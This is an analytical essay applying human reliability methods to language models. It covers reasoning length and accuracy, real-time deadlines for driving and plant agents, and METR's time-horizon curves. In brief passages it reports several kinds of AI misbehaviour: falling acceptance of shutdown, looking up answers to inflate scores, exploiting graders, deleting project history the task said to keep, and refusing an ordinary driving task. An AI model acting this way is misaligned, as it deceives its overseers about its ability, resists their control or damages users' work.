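In SPAR-H, extra time never raises the error probability, but in some tests of language models, accuracy falls as the model reasons for longer. Researchers call this inverse scaling in test-time compute. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to look for this effect and tested nine models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

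### The tasks and the size of the falls

The simplest tasks ask the model to count two things while ignoring irrelevant details. In one, the model must say how many games a person has, given that the person has a board game and a video game but does not know which ones. The irrelevant details are a 13% chance that the games come from abroad, a 61% chance that the board game came from a friend and the video game from that friend's friend, and the friend's view that the person is highly unlikely to have more than 38 games and highly likely to have an even number.

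Claude Opus 4 gave the correct answer, two, when it had no reasoning budget. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, its reasoning included two as a possible answer several times but kept returning to the percentages. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

Other counting questions contain Python code instead of probabilities, and some imitate famous puzzles. One describes a room where two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the "birthday paradox" and tried to apply its solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra irrelevant sentences made the puzzle harder to recognise.

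In a second kind of task, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such as study, sleep and stress. Hours of study predict the grade best, but with more reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. For a student whose actual grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. Showing the models other students' habits and grades removed the effect for every model except o3-mini.

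The third kind is the zebra puzzle, in which the model uses dozens of clues to work out which person in a row has which hobby, sport and so on. The largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve with direct reasoning. The models had 16,000, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain their errors.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled runs, they either gave the model a token budget in the prompt and told it to use all of it or, for OpenAI's models, chose a low, medium or high setting. In the natural runs, the prompt mentioned no budget. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

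| Task | Controlled length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probabilities | All three Claude models fell, Opus 4 from nearly 100% to 85–90%; no clear fall in the other six | Seven of nine models fell; DeepSeek R1 went from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, with Python code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Opus 4 fell by less; most other models changed little |
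| Grades, no examples | Four models got worse and one improved | Two models got worse |
| Zebra puzzles | Four models improved and five had no clear trend | All nine models fell |

The researchers also asked models how they felt about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the 15 safety-related tests showed no clear trend. The shutdown answers are stated preferences, so they would not count towards a task's error probability.

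### Why longer runs can fail more often

The zebra puzzles show why a correlation between reasoning length and error is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes error. All nine models did worse in their longer runs when the researchers left the length open, but none clearly did worse with longer reasoning when the researchers set the length.

Harder questions tend to draw both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so the two would correlate even if longer reasoning did no harm. Ranking five answers to the same question by length removes that problem, but a wrong turn may still make a run longer and also cause it to fail.

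Suppose a model gets stuck in 20% of its runs. Stuck runs are always longer than the others and are right 40% of the time, while the others are right 95% of the time. Among five runs, the shortest is almost never stuck, so its accuracy is 95%. The longest is stuck 67% of the time, so its accuracy is only 58%. This 37-point gap arises because the longest run is more likely to be a stuck one, not because length itself lowers accuracy.

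*When More Thinking Hurts* examined 312 long runs that a model had ended by itself. In 71% of them, the model reconsidered its answer with phrases such as "wait" or "actually", and these runs were 12% less accurate than the rest. The paper treats this as evidence of overthinking, meaning reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. But a model may also reconsider more often because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

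Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar contrast when they studied how consistent a model's errors are. They divided error into bias, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option, and variance, as when its choice changes from run to run. Their measure of inconsistency is

variance / (bias² + variance).

For each question, runs longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more inconsistent. Raising the reasoning budget improved accuracy, and inconsistency fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning in a run may therefore be a useful warning sign even when a larger budget would help on average.

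The distinction also affects what an operator can do about the errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for a diagnosis, but usually not for an action the agent cannot undo.

### Objections to the controlled runs

The controlled runs avoid the problem of stuck runs because every question gets the same budgets. However, telling a model to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question may suggest to it that the question has a hidden difficulty.

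Gema and colleagues repeated some tests with a prompt that said the model need not use its whole budget, instead of ordering it to use every token. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the counting questions with probabilities, but Opus 4 lost less accuracy than before on the Python version, so the order explains only part of the effect. An order to use every token fixes how much time the model spends. The milder prompt only sets a limit, which is closer to the time available in human reliability analysis, where a crew with an hour to respond can act after ten minutes.

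A more serious limitation is that Gema and colleagues designed their questions to make accuracy fall with more reasoning, and they acknowledge that most are artificial. They found no such fall on ordinary school arithmetic, even with simple irrelevant facts added. On the counting questions, distractors about philosophy or psychology lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The results show that more reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it would in normal use.

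Irrelevant information is common in real work, though. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added it to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 62.5 when each question came with an unrelated chat, and to 48.0 when it came with a passage written to mislead. Accuracy also fell as reasoning grew longer, but this is again a correlation. An agent diagnosing a plant fault would see many readings unrelated to the fault, so tests without irrelevant information could underestimate the agent's failure rate.

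### Cutting the same reasoning at different points

Another way to isolate the effect of length is to cut one finished chain of reasoning at many points and make the model answer from each shortened version. The question and the content of the reasoning stay the same, so only the length varies.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six open models, generating 16 answers at each cut. If A(j) is the share of correct answers after j steps, the loss from overthinking is

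highest A(j) − A(full chain).

The average loss was 9.0 percentage points, ranging from 1.8 on the MATH500 contest problems to 17.0 on the GPQA science questions.

Some of this loss is probably chance, because the formula picks the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 33 cuts, about the number in a chain of average length. The highest of the 33 measured accuracies would average about 75%, giving an apparent loss of 25 points even with no overthinking. The changes between neighbouring cuts are better evidence of overthinking. Late in a chain, most steps didn't change accuracy, but in some stretches more steps lowered it than raised it.

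In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on models that answer questions about images. They distinguished wasteful overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer but doesn't change it, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. Stopping one model at its first correct answer would have raised its accuracy on a set of diagram questions from 83.6% to 90.7%.

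Models lost a correct answer on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions without options. A model that keeps changing its guess may hit the right answer by luck, but if luck were the main explanation, the multiple-choice rate should be the higher one. Only someone with the answer key could stop a model as soon as it reaches the right answer. Ordinary early-stopping methods shortened the reasoning but did not reduce harmful overthinking, since they cannot detect when the current answer is right.

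### Results for 2026 models

Tests of newer models usually compare effort settings on the same tasks. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) fixed its plan before running 66 tasks that test scientific judgement. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 93.6% and 94.6% at all four effort settings. On the 85 visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate when it spent 31 times as much per task.

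Some models still score worse with more reasoning. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy score rose from 0.156 to 0.942 with more effort, but that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did worse after one increase in effort. In *Reveree* (2026), a test of reverse-engineering software, Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra high. Those scores are consistent with 15, 14 and 13 successes in 29 tasks, so each drop may come from a single task.

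The clearest fall comes from *CLASHarness* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer.

| Model | Change from low to high effort, in points | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +7.0 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.7 | 33 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.2 | 33 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −10.5 | 0 | 63 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the last row. But each agent had only 20 steps, and higher effort tended to make runs longer, so some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's new failures may come from running out of steps. Those failures would count towards P_t (lateness), not P_c (errors made with enough time). Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later model, shows almost no change.

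Smaller falls are often hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If each of these 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. When the researchers ran another set of tasks four times, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

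Gains from higher effort can also be misleading if the model looks up the answer. In the original version of a software test that Sun and colleagues used, the project's history sometimes contained the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. Its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1% when the history was removed and internet access was restricted.

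For 2026 models, more reasoning usually helps or makes little difference, and it makes answers clearly worse only for particular models and tasks. None of these tests included the original counting questions, so newer models may still fail on those.

### Two ways to change the time factor

SPAR-H would greatly underestimate how often Opus 4 fails the counting questions at the longest reasoning budget. Suppose "nearly 100%" means that Opus 4 failed 1% of them without extended reasoning. An analyst who treated the longest budget as expansive time would multiply that rate by 0.01 and predict one failure in 10,000. The measured failure rate was 10% to 15%, at least a thousand times higher.

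One fix is to let the multiplier vary by task type and exceed 1. The multiplier should apply only to P_c, because a larger budget still lowers the chance of running out of tokens. The analyst would need failure rates for the same tasks at two or more budget settings, separately for each model and task type. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 2,300 independent runs per setting.

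The analyst would also need a rule for assigning a new task to a type. Checking whether the task contains irrelevant information is too crude, because simple irrelevant facts did no harm in school arithmetic and the Python distractors affected Opus 4 and o3 in opposite ways. The Human Cognitive Reliability model had a similar problem, because the simulator data did not support its three types of behaviour.

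The other repair is a curve with an optimum. Suppose a model finds the right answer at a constant rate r per thousand tokens, later abandons it at a lower rate a, and never returns to it. After b thousand tokens, the probability that its current answer is right is

r / (r − a) × (e^(−ab) − e^(−rb)).

The probability of a correct answer is highest at b = ln(r/a) / (r − a). With r = 0.5 and a = 0.02, the model is right 62% of the time after 2,000 tokens, 87% after 6,700 and 70% after 20,000. If a is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−rb), which only rises as b increases, like the curves for control-room crews.

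To estimate r and a, an analyst would need to cut chains of reasoning at many points, on tasks like those the agent will face. The analyst should choose the best budget on one set of tasks and measure the failure rate on another, to avoid mistaking a lucky measurement for the optimum. One budget still would not suit every run. Guan and colleagues found that the loss from overthinking differed by an average of 10 percentage points between two runs of the same model on the same question.

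An operator could avoid estimating the curve by starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check finds the answer wrong. Sun and colleagues report that this method did at least as well as always using the highest effort, for every model and test. The check has to come from outside the model, however. In one run at maximum effort, GLM-5.2 checked its work more than it had at lower effort, yet it deleted part of a project's history that the task required it to keep.

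## AI models that must act before a real deadline

A token cap limits how much a model can compute, but a task such as fixing a software bug stays the same whether the model uses 2,000 tokens or 200,000. In other settings, the situation changes while the model computes. A fault in a plant can spread, and a car keeps moving. Events outside the model then set the deadline, and latency uses up the available time. Latency is the delay between the model receiving information and its answer taking effect, and it includes network delays and queues as well as computation.

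### Late or wrong

A model that faces a deadline can fail by answering too late, or by answering in time but wrongly:

P(failure) = P(late) + P(in time) × P(wrong, given in time).

This is the NRC's formula for human error in another form, with P(late) as P_t and P(wrong, given in time) as P_c.

Two hypothetical models have lognormal response times, like those of control-room crews, with σ = 0.5. The fast model has a median response time of 2 seconds and is wrong 10% of the time. The slow model has a median of 6 seconds and is wrong 3% of the time.

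| Deadline | Fast model late | Fast model fails | Slow model late | Slow model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 8% | 17% | 79% | 80% |
| 8 seconds | 0.3% | 10% | 28% | 30% |
| 12 seconds | 0.02% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| 20 seconds | almost never | 10% | 0.8% | 4% |

With an 8-second deadline, the slow model fails three times as often as the fast one, mostly because it is late. With a 20-second deadline, it fails less than half as often as the fast one. The two models fail equally often when the deadline is about 12.4 seconds. The slow model would do better on a test without a time limit, whatever deadline it faced in use.

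The table assumes that quick and slow answers are equally likely to be wrong. Harder cases usually take longer, so an analyst should measure the second term on answers that met the deadline instead of taking it from an untimed test.

### Games that do not wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that advance after a set number of tokens. If the model has not chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as carrying straight on. The model crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner who acts independently. Scores run from 0 to 1.

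DeepSeek R1, which reasoned at length before acting, scored an average of 0.92 when the games allowed 32,000 tokens per step. Its average fell to 0.05 when they allowed 4,000, mainly because it acted too late. DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, acted in time, but its average fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones, mainly because it chose the wrong actions.

These games measure time in tokens instead of seconds. The DeepSeek models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so even the fastest games allowed about three minutes per move. At that speed, a model would generate about 25,000 tokens in the 20 minutes that the control-room crew had for its diagnosis.

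Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained three versions of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to guide a frog through traffic. For the first version, the game paused while the model reasoned. For the second, budget forcing made the model answer before every game step. For the third, the game kept running during training and gradually sped up. They counted a failure as late if a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, and as wrong if the model moved the frog into danger. The table shows results from 2,048 games per cell on a task that none of the versions had trained on.

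| Tokens per game step | Game paused in training | Forced to answer every step | Game running in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51% late, 0% wrong | 0% late, 3% wrong | 3% late, 2% wrong |
| 200 | 92% late, 0% wrong | 0% late, 72% wrong | 5% late, 3% wrong |
| 100 | 99.7% late, 0% wrong | 0% late, 73% wrong | 12% late, 0.1% wrong |
| 50 | 100% late, 0% wrong | 0% late, 76% wrong | 19% late, 12% wrong |

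Forcing an answer removed late failures but produced many wrong moves once the budget fell to 200 tokens. As the budget shrank, the third version kept both kinds of failure low for longest. At 50 tokens, its P(late) was 0.19 and its P(wrong, given in time) was 0.117/0.81, or 14%. Its total failure probability was therefore 0.19 + 0.117, or 31%.

These figures are for whole games, each with many small deadlines. If a game ends early because the model was late, the model has had little chance to make a wrong move, so the zeros at the bottom of the first column are weak evidence of accuracy.

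### Answers that lose value gradually

Some answers have no fixed deadline but lose value the longer they take. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated stock trading in which faster agents got better prices, and had models play the fighting game Street Fighter against each other. They sped models up by storing their numbers at lower precision, which also makes the models less accurate. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model trading stocks and a 3-billion-parameter model fighting a full-precision copy of itself.

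| Trading: response time | Daily return | Street Fighter: response time | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,302 ms | 17.2% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 801 ms | 23.1% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 713 ms | 26.5% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

In both tests the best version was neither the fastest nor the most accurate. The game accepts a new move only about every 200 milliseconds, so responding faster brought no benefit, and the lower accuracy still led to more defeats. Each win rate comes from 40 matches, so the rise from 72.5% to 80% is only three extra wins and could be chance, but the collapse at the fast end is clear. The trading results cover two stocks on one day and depend on the simulator's rule for how prices worsen with delay. To use the late-or-wrong formula here, an analyst would have to choose a cutoff after which an answer counts as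 late. Without a cutoff, expected loss is a better measure than failure probability.

An answer can also go out of date while software is still acting on it. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, tested applications that keep applying a model's last decision until a new one arrives. One application pauses a call recording while a customer reads out card details. They measured the share of time the decision in force was correct, averaged over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

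GPT-6 Astra, at low effort, was right 99.9% of the time when response time was ignored, but when it counted, the decision in force was correct only 49.5% of the time. Astra's median response took 2.35 seconds, and its decision in force was outdated 47% of the time. Jev, the model that chose answers from truncated reasoning in an earlier experiment, took 0.23 seconds. It was right 62.4% of the time when response time was ignored and 58.5% when it counted. With response time counted, Jev's decision in force was outdated 4% of the time and wrong because of errors of judgement 35% of the time.

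Response delay explains much of Astra's loss. If a model always decides correctly but takes L seconds to respond, and a scenario of H seconds needs K different decisions, the model has the wrong decision or none in force for a fraction KL/H of the time. This holds as long as each decision stays right for longer than L. With updates eight seconds apart, a scenario lasts 480 seconds and needs about 23 decisions, so with L at 2.35 seconds the predicted loss is 23 × 2.35/480, or 11%. Astra's measured loss at that pace was 12.5%.

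### Cars and robots

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general-purpose models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked with cones. The models saw camera images and set the steering and speed, while a safety driver sat ready to brake. The car kept following its current command while the model worked on the next one, and braked if the current command expired first. Each model had up to three attempts.

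| Model | Median response time | Best share of the course completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 seconds | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 seconds | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 seconds | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 seconds | 45% |

Astra took over five minutes on a course that a person could drive in less than a minute. Response time alone does not explain the ranking. Sol responded almost as fast as Astra, but on every attempt it failed at the first corner, where it misread which side of the cones the lane was on. Fable responded the slowest but came second, partly because the car stopped and waited whenever a command expired.

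Latency still contributed to some failures. The car had typically moved about four metres between the camera image and the moment Astra's commands took effect. Fable's last turn on its best attempt relied on an image that was 20 seconds old. We cannot estimate a failure rate from these results because each model had only one trial and the attempts built on each other.

During development, Astra also often refused to drive until the researchers reworded the task and simplified the tools' output. A lognormal curve covers only runs that eventually produce an answer. If some runs end in refusal, the analyst has to add their share to P(late), because those runs never produce a command.

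Models built for driving are much faster. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) sets a budget of 100 milliseconds for quick reactions and 300 for slower deliberation, which assumes that the car has a fast fallback on board. In *RAD-LAD* (2026), a language-based planner takes 43 milliseconds without reasoning and 102 with ten reasoning tokens. Each token therefore takes about six milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond budget leaves room for only nine. *FlashDrive* (2026) reduces the response time of a larger reasoning model from 717 to 151 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, this reduces the distance the car travels before the model responds from ten metres to two.

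Such single figures do not show how often a model misses its budget. Jefferson and colleagues point out the same problem for crews. Suppose a driving model has a median response time of 151 milliseconds and a budget of 300 milliseconds. If its response times are lognormal, it would be late 8% of the time at σ = 0.5 and 0.03% of the time at σ = 0.2. A model that always writes the same number of tokens should be closer to 0.03% than one that reasons for as long as the problem seems to need.

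### A simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant. The agents could change targets for temperature, pressure and other quantities, or start standby pumps. In 20 scenarios with equipment faults, the plant stopped 18 times without an agent. With a check on each proposed action, three of the four models each reduced this to between five and eight stops.

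The simulation paused during each decision, so P(late) was zero by design and the remaining stops, in 25% to 40% of scenarios, had other causes. A separate analysis found no single action that would have prevented a stop in the four scenarios where the plant lost condenser cooling. Five stops may therefore be close to the fewest an agent could achieve with these controls.

Checking an action can reduce errors, but it takes time. An agent in this system could submit up to four proposals per decision, and some checks simulated the next 30 minutes of plant operation. If the plant kept running while the agent decided, each extra proposal would raise P(late). A poor check can also raise the second term. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times without a check, 7 times when fixed rules checked the proposals, and 15 times when the model judged its own proposals.

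Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, considered response times in simulations of a mixing unit and a stirred reactor. They report that small language models found valid recovery actions quickly enough for both processes. If an agent finds no acceptable plan within a fixed time, a safety system takes over.

### A fast controller beneath a slow planner

Designers often give urgent decisions to a fast controller and leave slower planning to a larger model. The driving system in *AutoMoT* (2026) takes 117 milliseconds when each action waits for reasoning and 37 when reasoning runs separately and less often. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a robot's action module replans at every control step, using the latest finished output of a slower module that interprets the scene. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot that carries out one batch of movements while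 its model computes the next, which takes 80 milliseconds. The simulated chemical plant is similar, with eight conventional controllers beneath the language model.

This arrangement lowers P(late), because the fast layer can act without waiting for the planner. But it may raise P(wrong, given in time), because the fast layer may follow an outdated plan. Fresh information can reduce that risk. When Schneider and colleagues showed their model each new game state while it was reasoning, its score on the practised tasks in a snake game rose from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per step. At 50 tokens per step, it rose only from 0.55 to 0.60, perhaps because the model had too little time to use the new information.

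### Answers that are usable at any moment

A system can also give a quick answer first and improve it if time allows. Suppose the two hypothetical models run side by side, with independent response times, and the slow model's answer replaces the fast one's if it arrives within 8 seconds. The slow answer meets that deadline in 72% of cases and is wrong in 3% of those. In the remaining cases the system keeps the fast answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. The total failure probability is about 5%, compared with 10% for the fast model alone and 30% for the slow one. P(late) falls almost to zero, and P(wrong, given in time) lies between the two models' error rates.

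Lin and Wang found a smaller gain when they combined recorded answers in this way. A fast model, Perplexity Decider, had the correct decision in effect 63.4% of the time, and adding Astra's corrections raised this to 69.5%. With updates one second apart, Jev alone scored 56.7%. The score fell to 49.4% when another model's slow corrections could overwrite answers Jev had based on newer information. Rejecting these outdated corrections kept the score at 56.7%.

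In AgileThinker, the system that Wen and colleagues propose, a fast model reads a slow model's unfinished reasoning and chooses a move before each step. As the token budget fell from 32,000 to 4,000, AgileThinker's average score dropped from 0.90 to 0.58, while R1's dropped to 0.05. The method did much worse in tests by Schneider and colleagues, which used a smaller model and allowed at most 400 tokens per step. That limit may have left the fast model with almost no reasoning to read.

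### Fallback actions

A fallback is an action the system takes when no answer arrives in time, such as braking the car or shutting down the plant. It leaves P(late) unchanged but makes lateness less harmful:

P(failure) = P(late) × P(fallback fails) + P(in time) × P(wrong, given in time).

The fallback also takes time, which shortens the model's deadline. Suppose the slow model's task has an 8-second deadline and a fallback that takes 3 seconds and fails one time in 20. The model then has only 5 seconds and is late 64% of the time, but the total failure probability is 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.03, or about 4%, compared with 30% without the fallback.

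However, the fallback would run in nearly two-thirds of cases. If it shuts down the plant, the analyst must decide whether a safe shutdown counts as a success, as it does in the 4% total failure rate, or as a failure. If the task is to keep the plant running, every shutdown is a failure, and the total rises to about 65%.

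## METR's time-horizon curve and the half-life model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) shows how an agent's success rate falls as the time people need to complete a task increases. Its curves do not measure the effect of tighter deadlines or token caps.

### How METR builds the curve

The 2025 version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They came from a new set of short tasks and two existing collections of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. Each task is self-contained, and software scores the result. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which should take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

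To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer.

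METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a failure after three hours still shows that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that counting failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

After the agent has attempted each task six times, METR's staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results against the logarithm of the time each task takes a human. The probability of success is then log-logistic, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human's time and h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. If β is 1, a task of length h/4 has odds of four to one, or an 80% success rate, so the 80% horizon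 is h/4. METR's 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a β very close to 1.

A single slope describes the whole curve, so the 80% horizon depends on results at every task length. METR warns that improving only on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the fitted success rate on short tasks.

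### The latest horizons

The table gives 50% horizons with 95% confidence intervals. The first four rows come from the January 2026 revision, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
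| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures for the newer models may be slightly too high. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit, and this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

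METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wider for the best models because those models fail few tasks in the suite. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% time horizon lies near or beyond the end of the tested range, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

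METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The report also gives a doubling time for the horizon of about 3.6 months.

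The 16-hour warning applied to the older suite, so it does not rule out a horizon of a week. However, most human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

The figure also applies to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

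### Ord's half-life model

A log-logistic curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with an explanation attached. He assumed a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. An agent's success rate on a task of length t is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

In the half-life model, the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

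Ord's proposed mechanism is a long series of subtasks that must all succeed but need not be equally long. With a one-hour half-life, a ten-minute subtask succeeds 89% of the time, and six in a row all succeed 50% of the time. A 20-minute subtask followed by forty one-minute subtasks also succeeds 50% of the time, because only the total length matters. This is the per-step rate model with length measured in human minutes instead of steps.

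The mechanism implies that agents rarely recover from a mistake, since one failed subtask fails the whole task. METR's 2025 summary supports part of this account, suggesting that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

The half-life determines every other horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for t:

2^(−t/h) = 0.8, so t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322h.

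The same calculation for a 99% success rate gives t = h × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145h, about 1/69 of the half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks and 99% of the time on 52-second tasks. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be about five seconds.

The model also predicts how long agents will take to reach higher reliability on tasks of a given length. The 80% horizon is 1.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind. At the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, these lags are about one year and three and a half years. In the January 2026 revision, horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days, which would shorten the lags to seven months and a little over two years.

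METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. The half-life model explains this similarity, because halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon. A log-logistic curve with a constant slope would also produce equal doubling times, so this result does not favour Ord's model over METR's.

Ord compared the two curves by drawing his own, an exponential, over METR's plots for six agents. It fitted better for some agents and worse for others, and he did not run a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR's estimate is 15 minutes. He considered the difference within the margin of error and preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two.

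METR's data on people did not fit as well. They succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours and still on more than 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 2^(−8), or 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But he also pointed out that the data mix people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern even if each person has a constant hazard. For example, if half of the people had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half had one of 12 hours, the group would succeed 52% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and 25% of the time on 12-hour tasks, close to METR's figures.

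### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton (January 2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve and found that the shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model and for people, meaning that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. κ was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

The next table compares the success rates that these curves predict when all of them have the same 50% horizon.

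| Task length | Half-life model (κ = 1) | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |

For the same horizon, a lower κ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. The last row also explains the human result, since κ = 0.37 predicts a 22% success rate on tasks eight times as long as the horizon.

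Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Each curve scored better for seven models, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide where most of the data lie, so METR's results are not enough to determine which is right.

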